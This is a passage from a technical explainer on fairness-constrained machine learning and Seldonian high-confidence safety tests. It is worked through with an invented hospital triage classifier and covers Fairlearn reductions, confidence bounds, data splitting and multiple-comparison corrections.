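λ ← max(0, λ + η · g(θ))

The step size η controls how fast the λ values change. Suppose η is 10 and the referral gap starts at 16 points, 6 over the 10-point limit. Then g_ref is 0.06 and λ_ref rises from 0 to 0.6. If the gap falls to 13 points in the next round, λ_ref rises to 0.9. If the gap then falls to 9 points, one inside the limit, λ_ref drops to 0.8. The staff only have to state the limit.

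For simple models, constraints and well-chosen penalties lead to the same solutions. This can fail for neural networks, but Barthakur and Chamon cite recent work showing that it still holds, under mild conditions, when the family of models is rich enough. They also warn that approximating exact equality with a very small tolerance can make the optimisation numerically unstable, so the hospital should not set its training limit at almost zero as a precaution.

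Small changes to a model usually don't flip any decisions, so the referral gap gives the program no direction in which to improve. Programs often limit the difference in average scores instead. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) did this with models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Their strictest setting allowed men's and women's average scores to differ by about 7 points, yet the logistic regression's decisions differed by only 0.25 points. On other data the decisions could differ by more than the scores, and Rivas and Frank do not claim that their limit holds for decisions. Developers should measure the decisions and adjust the training limit accordingly.

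The same experiment shows that accuracy can fall faster as the fairness gap narrows. The researchers trained the models to withstand deliberate tampering with the inputs, then tested them on tampered records. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of high earners a model classifies correctly and the share of other people it classifies correctly. For logistic regression, reducing the gap from about 19 points to 9 lowered balanced accuracy by 4.6 points. Reducing the gap from 9 to almost zero lowered balanced accuracy by another 8.3 points, about twice as much per point of gap reduction. The neural network showed a similar pattern.

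Reducing one gap can also open another. On untampered records, the neural network without a fairness constraint identified a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, by 8.7 points. With a mid-range constraint on average scores, the gap was the same size but favored women. These figures varied by about 5 points across only three seeds, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. Still, the hospital should check every candidate against both of its limits, including any that the candidate's training ignored.

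### The reductions method

Agarwal and colleagues found a way to do constrained training with ordinary software. Their method is available in Fairlearn, an open-source Python package. It reduces the fairness problem to a series of standard training problems in which some mistakes cost more than others, which is why they call it a reduction. For the referral limit, it works like this:

1. Train a model in the usual way, with every mistake costing 1.
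2. Measure how far each group's referral rate lies from the overall rate. Suppose the model refers group A too often.
3. Change the costs. For example, add 0.2 to the cost of referring anyone in group A and subtract 0.2 from the cost of referring anyone in group B.
4. Train a new model with these costs, measure again and repeat.
5. Stop when neither retraining nor changing the costs would improve the balance between errors and violations by more than a small preset amount.

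In step 3, missing an urgent patient in group A still costs 1, but referring that patient now costs 0.2 instead of nothing. The right decision is therefore worth 0.8. The same arithmetic gives a weight to every record:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patient | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Non-urgent patient | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Almost any training program accepts weights like these, so the method works with trees, logistic regression or neural networks. The model doesn't need a patient's group as an input to make a decision.

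The sizes of the adjustments come from Lagrange multipliers, which the program sets by a rule called exponentiated gradient:

λ_k = B · exp(s_k) / (1 + Σ exp(s_j))

Here s_k is the running total of violations of constraint k, multiplied by a step size, and B caps the sum of the multipliers. If models keep violating a constraint, it soon gets most of the available weight.

The result is a mixture of all the models trained along the way, called a randomized classifier. For each patient, it picks one of these models at random and uses its decision. If one model has a 14-point referral gap and another has a 4-point gap in the same direction, using each half the time gives a 9-point gap. Mixing can thus achieve trade-offs that no single model offers. But two patients with identical entries may get different decisions, which would be hard to defend in an emergency department. *FIFA* (2022) also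 notes that the software has to store all the intermediate models, which is impractical when they are large.

Developers who want a single model can use the method's other version, grid search. They fix a list of cost adjustments in advance, train one model for each and keep all the models as candidates. *Pairwise Fairness for Ordinal Regression* (2021), for example, used a grid of 100 adjustments to get a classifier that always gives the same answer for the same input. For two groups and a limit on referral rates, the grid has one dimension, because the adjustment for group A determines the one for group B. With four groups it has three dimensions, and 100 values in each would require training a million models.

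Users of either version can easily set the wrong limit. Fairlearn's constraint compares each group's rate with the overall rate, not the other group's, so the gap between two groups can be up to twice the number entered, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes. The hospital would have to enter 0.05 to limit the gap to 10 percentage points.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on income, reoffending, bar exam and occupation data, keeping a quarter of each data set for testing. Gaps varied far more than error rates did, so the models could usually become much fairer with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was a Dutch census data set, where errors increased the most in relative terms. The researchers also proved that, with high probability, violations on new data exceed the limit by at most an amount that shrinks as each group's number of records grows. This is reassuring about the method,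 but a hospital can't use it to determine whether a particular model has a gap of 9 points or 12. Thomas and colleagues found that Fairlearn violated at least one of their five fairness definitions in the student experiment.

### Predicting which candidate will pass

A Seldonian algorithm chooses its candidate by predicting the result of the safety test. UMass Amherst gives this rule for a simple version:

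maximise f̂(θ, D_c) subject to μ̂(θ, D_c) + 2 · t · σ̂(θ, D_c) / √n_s ≤ 0 for every constraint

- D_c is the candidate data, and f̂ is performance on it, such as accuracy.
- μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the constraint's values on the candidate data.
- n_s is the number of safety records that the constraint applies to.
- t is a multiplier that depends on δ, about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and samples of this size.

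For the miss limit, each urgent patient counts as 0.95 if the model misses them and −0.05 if it doesn't, so the mean equals the miss rate minus 5%. Suppose a model misses 2.5% of urgent patients in the candidate data. The mean is then −0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.156. With 600 urgent patients in the safety data, the left side of the rule is −0.025 + 2 × 1.65 × 0.156/√600, or about −0.004, so the model is predicted to meet the miss limit. The referral gap needs a similar calculation, with a multiplier of 1.96 because the gap could go in either direction.

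The rule uses the size of the safety data because it is meant to predict the result of a test on those data. The candidate data are four times as large, so using their size would halve the margin and make the prediction too optimistic.

Even so, the prediction tends to be overconfident, because the search repeatedly uses the same candidate data. Suppose developers train 100 models that all have a true referral gap of 7 points. With 4,000 records from each group, each measured gap would typically be off by about one point. If these errors were independent, the luckiest model would appear to have a gap of about 4.2 points. The search would favour that model, but it would pass the safety test's referral limit only about a quarter of the time. Software that automatically tries hundreds of model types and settings makes this worse, because every extra model adds another chance of a lucky measurement.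 UMass Amherst reports that the overconfidence appears when improving performance conflicts with meeting the constraint.

This is why the rule contains a 2, which doubles the width of the interval. UMass Amherst calls this "a hack" because the choice of 2 has no theoretical basis. Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023) also double the interval in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, and use a Lagrange multiplier to find models that satisfy the wider version.

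Doubling would make sense even without overfitting. Suppose a model's measurements are exactly right and its predicted bound, without doubling, lies on the limit. The safety sample is about as likely to make the model look worse as better, so it would fail about half the time. If the doubled bound lies on the limit instead, the model passes that constraint about 95% of the time.

Suppose the hospital ends up with these five candidates, measured on the candidate data:

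| Candidate | Accuracy | Referral gap (points) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision trees, usual threshold | 91% | 7 | 14% |
| 2. The same trees, lower threshold | 86% | 5 | 3.5% |
| 3. Logistic regression with a penalty | 85% | 6 | 4% |
| 4. Constrained training, moderate limit | 84% | 3 | 2.5% |
| 5. Constrained training, strict limit | 81% | 1 | 2% |

Candidate 2 is better than candidate 3 in every column, so candidate 3 is dominated and the hospital can drop it. None of the others is dominated, because each has higher accuracy than the candidates below it and lower rates of harm than those above it. To choose among them, the hospital predicts the upper bounds that the safety test would produce. They have to stay within 10 points for the gap and 5% for misses:

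| Candidate | Gap, plain interval | Misses, plain interval | Gap, doubled | Misses, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 16.3% | 15.1 | 18.7% |
| 2 | 9.3 | 4.7% | 13.6 | 6.0% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 3.5% | 11.7 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 5.4 | 2.9% | 9.8 | 3.9% |

The most accurate candidate fails by a wide margin. With the plain interval, the hospital would put forward candidate 2. With the doubled interval, only candidate 5 qualifies, so the hospital would put that one forward and lose five points of accuracy.

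That is a lot to give up, but candidate 2 has only about a 40% chance of passing both parts of the safety test, even if its measurements are exactly right. Candidate 4 has about an 85% chance and candidate 5 more than 95%. Widening the interval by half instead of doubling it would select candidate 4. The hospital can use either width without affecting the guarantee, which comes from the safety test and not from the prediction. But if new records are hard to get, candidate 5 is the better choice, since a failure would use up the safety data.

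More safety data would also help. With about 1,550 safety records from each group instead of 1,000, candidate 4 would satisfy the doubled rule, and the hospital would gain three points of accuracy. The extra records would have to be new, because the developers have already trained on the candidate data.

### When fairness does not carry over to new data

A model can satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) measured how often this happens and tried a remedy. They split the training data in half, fitted the model on one half and set the Lagrange multipliers, which penalise constraint violations, on the other. A model that satisfied a fairness constraint only by overfitting to the first half would then still be penalised.

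They compared this with ordinary constrained training on all the data, averaging over 100 random splits. The table shows how far the worst constraint exceeded its limit on test data, in percentage points, with the error rate in brackets:

| Data | Ordinary constrained training | Separate data for the multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 2.2 (17.3%) | −0.8 (19.9%) |
| Adult income | 1.1 (15.6%) | 0.5 (16.9%) |
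| COMPAS | 3.8 (35.3%) | 0.4 (37.8%) |
| Business listings | 7.3 (22.2%) | 7.2 (22.1%) |

With ordinary training, the models in the first three rows met all the constraints on the training data. The COMPAS result is the most worrying because the constraints appeared to remove the whole violation in training but removed less than a fifth of it on test data, where a model trained without constraints exceeded the limit by 4.6 points. Cotter and colleagues chose neural networks more complex than these data needed because such models overfit, so a simpler model might have done better.

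The separate data helped in three of four cases but lowered accuracy by one to three points, partly because each model had fewer records to learn from. The safety test is still necessary, because two of the improved models slightly exceeded their limits on average.

In recent work, Rivas and Frank took a related precaution by setting aside 20% of their records for validation. From each training run, they kept the best version of the model that met the limit on those records, and all 30 of their constrained runs produced such a version. The hospital could likewise hold back some of its 8,000 candidate records and measure its five candidates on those.

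### When the random seed changes the result

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained the same small neural network 50 times on American income data, changing only the random choices. Overall performance barely changed, but the difference in error rates between men and women varied widely, mainly because of the order in which the program went through the records. When the researchers kept that order fixed and changed only the network's starting values, most of the variation disappeared.

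The order of the training records matters because each batch adjusts the model, and the latest batches have the most influence. Predictions for under-represented groups are less stable, so the order affects them more. Changing the order for a single pass through the data could make a model much fairer with little effect on its overall performance, but a dishonest developer could use the same method to make it less fair.

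Fixing the seed does not always make a classifier's fairness reproducible. *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, by Qian, Pham and colleagues, compared training runs with identical data, settings, hardware and seed, and found that variation introduced by the software changed fairness measures by up to 12.6%. In an example from Qian (2022), measured unfairness was 17.9% in one run and 20.4% in an identical rerun, on either side of a 20% threshold from a US legal case. Methods for reducing bias don't reliably reduce this variation, and fairness became more variable in 53 of the 154 experiments that used them.

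Some methods are more stable. *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021) reports a standard deviation of only 0.006 in its measure of demographic parity across five seeds. Five runs are few, but developers can easily make the same check on their own method. To save compute, Ganesh and colleagues suggest measuring how much fairness changes between passes through the data in a single run, which they found to be a good substitute for repeated runs.

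Variation across seeds is partly useful to the hospital, because some of the resulting models really are fairer than others. The developers can legitimately choose one of these models, provided they don't mistake a lucky measurement for a fair model. They must then test and release that exact model. Many teams retrain on all their data after choosing a method, but here that would produce a new model with an unknown gap, and the safety test's result would not apply to it.

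### When the search finds nothing

Sometimes no candidate is predicted to pass the held-out test. The limits may be too strict for the amount of data, or the search may have missed a suitable model. Agarwal and colleagues found that their grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest gaps on the training data, although its results on test data closely matched those of the randomized classifier.

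The hospital already knows that its two limits can be met, because a model that refers everyone meets both. If the search finds no model that meets them, the problem is in the search. The developers can restart it from the model that refers everyone, which is useless but meets the limits, and improve accuracy from there. They can also add more values to the grid or try another type of model.

If the models meet the limits on the records used for fitting but not on the held-back candidate records, they are overfitting, and simpler models or more training data should help. If they meet the limits on both but the predicted bounds are too high, the hospital needs more safety data or candidates with lower rates of harm. In these cases, the developers should leave the safety data unopened, because running a test they expect to fail would waste it.

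## Testing one candidate on held-out data

When the developers have a candidate they expect to pass, they open the safety data and run the candidate on it once. Suppose further training has produced a sixth candidate, better than the five in the last section. On the 2,000 safety records, it refers 420 of the 1,000 patients in group A and 380 of the 1,000 in group B, and it misses 18 of the 600 urgent patients. The measured referral gap is 4 percentage points, against a limit of 10, and the miss rate is 3%, against a limit of 5%. The true figures could be higher, and there are several ways to calculate how much higher.

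### Three upper confidence bounds

**Hoeffding's inequality**, published in 1963, gives this bound on the true mean of n values that lie between 0 and 1:

sample mean + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For the miss limit, each urgent patient counts as 1 if the model misses them and 0 if it doesn't, so the mean is the miss rate. With δ = 0.05 and n = 600, the bound is 0.03 + 0.05, or 8.0%, and the candidate fails. The formula requires only that the records be independent and the values have a known range. But it adds the same 5 points whether a model misses 3% of patients or 50%, even though a 3% rate varies much less from sample to sample than a 50% rate. At a measured rate of 3%, the hospital would need about 3,750 urgent patients to lower this bound to 5%.

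**Student's t** uses the variation in the sample:

sample mean + t · s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the values, and t is about 1.65 for samples of this size. The bound is 4.1%, so the candidate passes. The formula assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is nearly true for large samples. The formula can be very inaccurate when events are rare and there are few records. If a model misses none of 20 urgent patients, s is zero, the bound is 0%, and the model passes any limit. But a model with a true miss rate just over 5% would miss none of 20 urgent patients about 36% of the time.

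**The exact binomial bound**, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, works for anything that either happens or doesn't. Here, it is the miss rate at which a model would produce 18 or fewer misses in 600 exactly 5% of the time. That rate is 4.4%, below the 5% limit, so the candidate passes. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent rule that is easier to compute. The candidate passes if a model exactly at the limit would have a chance of δ or less of doing at least as well. A model that misses 5% of urgent patients would miss 18 or fewer of 600 about 1.1% of the time, well below δ. Under this rule, the hospital can accept at most 20 misses.

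All three bounds require independent records. If one patient came to the department five times, those visits are likely to resemble each other, so they carry less information than one visit from each of five patients. The simplest remedy is to keep one randomly chosen visit per patient.

### From rates to a gap or a ratio

The referral limit compares two rates, so the hospital needs a bound on their difference. One method is to find a range for each rate and combine the ranges. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics* shows how software can do this automatically, one arithmetic operation at a time. With Hoeffding's inequality and half of δ for each group, the margin is √(ln(40)/2,000), or 0.043, and the steps are:

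1. Group A's rate lies between 0.377 and 0.463, and group B's between 0.337 and 0.423.
2. The difference, A minus B, lies between −0.046 and 0.126.
3. Its absolute value lies between 0 and 0.126.
4. Subtracting the tolerance of 0.10 gives a range for g from −0.100 to 0.026.

The upper end is above zero, so the answer is NSF.

Each group gets half of δ because the bound on the gap can be too low in two ways. If group A has the higher true rate, this happens only when A's upper limit is too low or B's lower limit is too high. The Seldonian Toolkit documentation page *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.BaseNode* describes giving separate shares of δ to each rate's lower and upper limits. Dividing δ equally among all four limits would raise the bound on the gap from 0.126 to 0.134.

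This method is strict because it allows for both rates being wrong by the full margin in opposite directions, which rarely happens. Hoeffding's inequality also applies directly to the difference:

|PR_A − PR_B| + √( ½ · ln(1/δ) · (1/n_A + 1/n_B) )

A normal approximation to the difference is tighter still:

|PR_A − PR_B| + 1.645 · √( PR_A(1 − PR_A)/n_A + PR_B(1 − PR_B)/n_B )

The table gives the bound on the gap from each method. In the last column, the safety data contain the same number of records, but only 100 come from group B:

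| Method | 1,000 from each group | 1,900 from A, 100 from B |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, each group separately | 0.126 (NSF) | 0.207 (NSF) |
| Hoeffding, on the difference | 0.095 (pass) | 0.166 (NSF) |
| Normal approximation | 0.076 (pass) | 0.122 (NSF) |

Thomas and colleagues use δ/2 for each direction of the gap, and the multiplier of 1.96 in the last section's predictions is also based on δ/2. This is stricter than necessary, because the true gap has only one direction and the test can err only in that direction. With 1,000 records from each group, using δ/2 would raise the normal bound to 0.083, which still passes, and Hoeffding's bound on the difference to 0.101, which just fails.

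Since the method for computing the bound can decide the result, the hospital has to choose it before looking at the safety data. Otherwise somebody could try several bounds and report whichever one passes.

For a limit on a ratio, such as the 80% rule, Thomas and colleagues also start from separate ranges for the two rates, because they have no unbiased way to estimate the ratio. The sixth candidate's measured ratio is 0.38/0.42, or 0.90. The lowest ratio consistent with the ranges in step 1 is 0.337/0.463, or 0.73, so the candidate would fail the 80% rule. Normal approximations for the two rates would raise this to 0.78, which is still below 0.80. A hospital would need more safety data to use the 80% rule than to use the 10-point limit.

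### Why it does not matter how the developers found the candidate

These bounds apply to a fixed model and a random sample. The developers chose their candidate after studying 8,000 records, so it may look odd to treat it as fixed. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the candidate data and all the random choices in training have turned out in some particular way. The candidate θ is then one particular model, and g(θ) is one particular number.
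2. The safety data are independent of all this, so they are still an ordinary random sample on which to test θ. The upper bound U therefore falls below g(θ) with probability at most δ.
3. If g(θ) is zero or less, the model is acceptable and returning it is no failure. If g(θ) is above zero, the procedure returns the model only when U is zero or less, which puts U below g(θ). By step 2, the chance of this is at most δ.
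4. The chance of failure is at most δ however the candidate data turned out, so it is at most δ overall:

Pr(g(a(D)) > 0) ≤ δ

The proof makes no assumption about how the developers found θ, so they could have trained one model or a million. UMass Amherst makes the same point about its own algorithm. A poor search leads to more NSF results, but it does not raise the failure probability above δ.

Step 2 is invalid if the safety data influenced the candidate in any way. This happens when a developer adjusts the model after looking at the safety results, but it can also happen by accident. A developer might fill in missing pulse readings with the average of all 10,000 records, or an automatic split might put one of a patient's visits in the safety data and another in the data used to choose the candidate. The effect may be tiny, but the proof no longer limits how large it can be. Seldonian ML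 mentions research on machine-checked proofs of these guarantees. Such a proof can rule out mistakes in the mathematics, but it can't show that the developer kept the safety data separate.

The proof also assumes that future patients resemble those in the safety data, which may stop being true after release.

### Quasi-Seldonian algorithms

In step 2, the bound must fall below the true value with probability at most δ. Hoeffding's inequality and the exact binomial bound guarantee this for any sample size. Student's t and the normal approximation satisfy this requirement only approximately, so an algorithm that uses either one is called quasi-Seldonian.

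For the hospital's miss limit, the t bound accepts up to 22 misses among 600 urgent patients, while the exact bound accepts up to 20. A model with a true miss rate just over 5% would have 22 or fewer misses about 7.5% of the time, so a hospital that asked for δ = 0.05 would get 0.075. With the exact bound, the chance of accepting this model is 3.2%. It is below 5% because misses come in whole numbers, and accepting a 21st would push the chance slightly above 5%.

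Designers use approximations because guaranteed bounds can require far more data. Thomas and colleagues compared two versions of a regression algorithm on their job-applicant example, with a tolerance of 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The version using Hoeffding's inequality needed around 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time. The version using Student's t needed around 10,000 and still failed less than 5% of the time. They also note that medical researchers routinely rely on the t-test, even in high-risk work.

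Most practical work makes the same choice. Seldonian ML's tutorial on fair credit decisions uses Student's t and describes its algorithms as quasi-Seldonian for that reason. Seldonian ML has also listed support for true Seldonian algorithms as a planned feature of its toolkit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) uses the t bound to test language models for harmful answers and gives Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative.

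Thomas and colleagues want designers to state their assumptions openly. They also object to calling a t-based algorithm Seldonian on the assumption that the sample mean is exactly normal, because with real data it is only approximately normal.

The hospital can use a different method for each requirement. The exact bound suits the miss limit because misses are rare and the bound permits only two fewer misses than Student's t. The normal approximation is reasonable for the referral gap because each group has 1,000 records and about 40% of each group are referred.

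### Testing for safety and fairness together

The sixth candidate has to meet both the miss limit and the referral limit. The framework's general guarantee allows up to a 10% chance that the returned model breaks at least one limit, but when a single candidate has to pass every test, the chance is at most 5%.

Suppose a candidate breaks the miss limit. The procedure returns it only if it passes the miss test, which happens at most 5% of the time, regardless of the referral test. The same reasoning applies to a candidate that breaks the referral limit. A candidate that breaks both must pass both tests, which is no more likely than passing either one. So the chance of returning a model that breaks any constraint is at most the largest δ. If the hospital had four patient groups, it could test all six gaps between them at δ = 0.05 without correcting for multiple tests.

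Each group's test needs a smaller δ when the groups can pass separately. Priye and colleagues study systems that act only when a prediction seems reliable, and they certify each group's error rate separately. With fifty groups there are fifty chances of a wrong certificate, so they divide δ by fifty. In their example, the limit on errors is 10%, the true error rate is 5%, and each group should have an 80% chance of getting its certificate. A single group needs 179 records for this. When there are fifty groups, each needs 450.

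For the hospital, an extra test makes NSF more likely, even for a good model. If the sixth candidate's true rates equal its measured ones, it has about an 86% chance of passing the referral test and a 73% chance of passing the miss test. Its chance of passing both is roughly 63% if the results are independent. Halving each δ as a precaution would reduce this to about 51%, and it is unnecessary because the chance of returning a bad model is already at most 5%.

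### What a pass means

Some descriptions of the framework make it easy to misread δ = 0.05 as a 95% chance that a model that passed the test is acceptable. *Conformal Policy Control* states the guarantee as a probability of at least 1 − δ that "the deployed policy satisfies the specified constraints". *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* similarly describes any model learned by such an algorithm as having at least that probability of being fair. UMass Amherst describes the guarantee more carefully, as a limit on the probability that the algorithm returns a model that breaks the constraint.

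How wrong this reading is depends on the candidates. Suppose that in 90 of 100 runs training produces a bad candidate, which passes 5% of the time, and in the other 10 it produces a good one, which passes half the time. On average, the procedure returns 4.5 bad models and 5 good ones. That keeps the promise, but about 47% of the returned models are bad. In general, the bad share of returned models is

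bδ / (bδ + (1 − b)q)

where b is the share of runs with a bad candidate, q is the chance that a good candidate passes, and bad candidates pass with probability δ. If only 10 of the 100 candidates were bad, the share would fall to about 1%. The hospital doesn't know b, so it can't calculate this for its own model. Besides training better candidates, it can improve its odds by using more safety data, so that good ones pass more often.

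The 47% also overstates the danger somewhat, because only candidates just over the limit pass as often as 5% of the time. In the exact test for misses, a model that misses 6% of urgent patients passes only about 0.2% of the time, and one that misses 10% almost never passes. A bad model that passes probably has a true miss rate only slightly above 5%.

### What to do after NSF

The test can return NSF even when the candidate is safe. A model with a true miss rate of 3%, well within the limit, would fail about 27% of the time by missing more than 20 of 600 patients.

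The hospital can get some idea of the cause from the measured rates. If the model missed 45 of the 600 patients, or 7.5%, it probably breaks the limit, and the developers should go back to training. With 25 misses, or 4.2%, the bound would be 5.8%. That model may well be acceptable, but its miss rate is too close to the limit for a test on 600 patients to show it.

Either way, the nurses continue doing triage. Chittepu and colleagues likewise suggest that a practitioner may go back to the base model if the new one fails. The hospital can then add the 2,000 used records to its candidate data, where they may help train a better model, and collect new safety data for the next test.

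Thomas and colleagues say that people with too little data should not drop the constraints and use an ordinary algorithm. They do mention a weaker standard, under which an algorithm could return any model unless somebody could use the same data to show with high confidence that the model breaks the limit.

Some fairness audits, like the trial of the intensive-care alert system, use a similar standard. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) includes a procedure that certifies a model as fair when a significance test finds no clear evidence of a gap. With 1,900 records from group A and 100 from group B, an ordinary significance test on the 4-point referral gap gives a p-value of about 0.42. The model would therefore count as fair, although its true gap could plausibly be 12 points. With 10,000 records from each group, the same 4-point gap would be highly significant, and the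 model would count as unfair. The Seldonian test would pass the model in that case, because the upper bound on the gap would be only about 5 points.

### How much data to hold out

There is no standard way to split the data between finding a candidate model and testing its safety, and UMass Amherst lists the question as an open problem. Developers can't find a good model if they have too little candidate data, but even a good model can't pass the safety test if too little data is left for it.

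The hospital can at least calculate how likely a good model is to pass. First it finds the largest number of misses that the exact bound accepts. Then it computes the chance that a model with a given true miss rate stays within that number. Priye and colleagues call this chance "availability". For the 5% miss limit, with 30% of patients urgent, it works out as follows:

| Safety records | Urgent patients | Misses allowed | Pass chance at 2% true miss rate | At 3% | At 4% |
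|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 8 | 85% | 45% | 15% |
| 2,000 | 600 | 20 | 99% | 73% | 24% |
| 4,000 | 1,200 | 47 | over 99% | 97% | 48% |

All of these models meet the limit, but the one that misses 4% of patients is more likely to fail than pass even with 4,000 safety records. The number of records needed depends largely on how far the true error rate is below the limit. In Priye and colleagues' example with fifty groups and a 10% limit, raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% increased the records needed per group from 450 to 13,407.

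For a model like the sixth candidate, 2,000 safety records are too few. Holding out 4,000 would raise its chance of passing both tests from about 63% to about 96%. The developers would have 6,000 records left for training instead of 8,000, which might make their models slightly worse. Holding out more still seems better, because an NSF result would use up all the hospital's safety data. The hospital has to decide how many records to hold out before training begins.

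The amount of data needed depends on the task. In an invented house-price example using a model with a single input, Hoag and colleagues found that their toolkit began to return models at around 1,000 records, including both training and test data.

### When one group is small

The last column of the referral table shows how much the size of the smaller group affects the bound. The total is still 2,000 records, but with only 100 from group B, the normal bound rises from 0.076 to 0.122. If the hospital doubled the group A records to 3,800, the bound would fall only to 0.121. Adding 100 records from group B instead would bring it just under 0.10, and the candidate would pass.

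Drawing similar numbers from each group is therefore better than copying the proportions in the population, but it can distort the overall miss rate. If group B made up 5% of patients but half of the safety data, the pooled rate would give group B far too much weight. The hospital could avoid this by applying the miss limit to each group separately, because a model that meets the limit in both groups also meets it overall. This needs no correction to δ, but it does require enough urgent patients in each group.

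The choice of method also matters when groups differ in size. For the gap in prediction errors, Thomas and colleagues pair records from one group with records from the other and leave out the larger group's extra records. With groups of 1,900 and 100 records, this would leave 1,800 unused and raise the bound on the referral gap from 0.122 to about 0.155.

Some groups are too small for any useful test. Even if a model misses nobody, the test set needs 135 urgent patients for the model to pass the 5% miss limit at δ = 0.001, compared with 59 at δ = 0.05. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* states that there may be no useful algorithm that gives the guarantee when the tolerance, δ and the data set are all very small.

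A hospital in this position can collect records for longer or ask similar hospitals for theirs. It can also merge small groups, as Priye and colleagues do, as long as it chooses the grouping before it looks at the safety data. But merging can hide the fact that a model works well for one group and badly for another. If none of these options is acceptable, the hospital can leave triage for the small group to the nurses until it has enough records. This is awkward to organise, and the group avoids the classifier's risks but also misses its benefits.

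## Choosing among several candidates

The hospital's developers may finish training with twenty promising candidates, which they could run on the safety data in a few seconds. If they test all twenty in the usual way and release one that passes, the chance of releasing a bad model can rise far above δ.

### Why one pass in twenty means little

Suppose all 20 candidates miss slightly more than the allowed 5% of urgent patients, so the hospital should release none of them. Suppose also that the test wrongly passes such a model 5% of the time. If every test used its own independent sample, all 20 candidates would fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and at least one would pass with probability 64%. Statisticians call this chance of at least one wrong pass the family-wise error rate. It is 23% with five candidates and 92% with fifty.

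The proof in the last section does not cover this case, because it assumes the candidate is fixed before anyone looks at the safety data. Here the hospital uses the safety data to choose which model to release, and the chosen model may have passed by luck.

In practice, the error rate would be lower than 64% because the hospital would run all 20 candidates on the same 2,000 records. A sample that makes one model look better than it is tends to do the same for similar models. Twenty copies of a single model would all pass or all fail, so the error rate would stay at 5%. For real candidates, the rate would be somewhere between 5% and 64%. A normal approximation puts it at about 34% if any two candidates have roughly half their misses in common. If they have nine tenths in common, it is about 14%, which is still nearly triple the 5% that the hospital asked for.

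The worst case from Thomas and colleagues, δ times the number of models, is 100% here. It comes from Boole's inequality, under which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Twenty candidates could reach 100% only if no two ever passed on the same sample. Models trained for the same task are unlikely to behave like that, but the limit is useful because it holds however the candidates are related.

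Having some good candidates among the twenty helps less than one might expect, because models slightly over a limit are often a little more accurate than models within it. Developers who release the most accurate candidate that passes will therefore tend to favor one that exceeds the limit but passed the test by chance.

### Testing one candidate, or correcting for all of them

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to test only one candidate, at the full δ, as the hospital has done so far. But the result then depends on which candidate the hospital picks. If it tests candidate 2, it gets NSF even if candidate 4 would have passed.

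Alternatively, the hospital can test all N candidates with a Bonferroni correction, testing each one at level δ/N. By Boole's inequality, the chance that any bad candidate passes is then at most N × δ/N = δ. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, each test uses 0.0025.

This takes more data. Suppose the observed referral gap is 4 percentage points and the limit is 10. For a candidate to pass with Hoeffding's inequality on the difference, the number of records n in each group must satisfy

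n ≥ ln(N/δ) / 0.06²

One candidate needs 833 records per group, and 20 candidates need 1,665. The table also shows what the correction does to the miss limit, using the exact binomial bound and the hospital's 600 urgent patients:

| Candidates tested | Records needed per group | Misses allowed | Pass chance at 3% true miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 833 | 20 | 73% |
| 5 | 1,280 | 17 | 47% |
| 20 | 1,665 | 15 | 28% |
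| 100 | 2,112 | 13 | 14% |

The number of records grows slowly, with the logarithm of N. But the hospital has only 1,000 safety records per group. Its sixth candidate, which missed 18 urgent patients, passes when tested alone but would fail as one of twenty. It would also narrowly fail the referral test, even with the tighter normal approximation, because the bound on its gap would rise from 7.6 points to 10.1.

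The Bonferroni correction does not require anyone to guess which candidate is best, so it suits two or three very different models. It is needlessly strict for twenty versions of the same model, which are likely to pass or fail together.

### Picking any model that passes

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, describe a general method that includes the Bonferroni design. They developed it for adjusting the settings of a trained model, such as its decision threshold, but it works for any list of candidates drawn up before the safety data are opened. For the hospital, it has three steps:

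1. For each candidate, state the hypothesis that it breaks the constraint.
2. Compute a p-value for each hypothesis. This is the chance that a model exactly at the limit would do at least as well on the safety data as the candidate did.
3. Use a procedure such as Bonferroni, which keeps the family-wise error rate at or below δ, to decide which candidates pass.

The sixth candidate has a p-value of 1.1% for the miss limit and, by the normal approximation, about 0.3% for the referral limit. It has to meet both limits, so its overall p-value is the larger of the two, 1.1%. The correction therefore depends only on the number of candidates, not the number of limits.

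The method's default p-value combines Hoeffding's inequality with a bound by Bentkus and works for scores anywhere between 0 and 1. It would be 3.1% for the sixth candidate's misses, so the exact binomial calculation is better here.

The theorem says that if the p-values are valid and the procedure controls the family-wise error rate, then

Pr(g(θ) ≤ 0 for every model θ that passes) ≥ 1 − δ

If no model passes, the answer is NSF. The p-values don't need to be independent, so the hospital can test every candidate on the same records.

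The theorem's guarantee covers every passing model at once. In at least 95% of runs, none of the models that pass is bad, so the developers can't pick a bad one, however they choose. They can take the most accurate passing model and measure that accuracy on the same safety data. With 20 uncorrected tests, a bad model is much more likely to pass, and choosing by accuracy may well select it.

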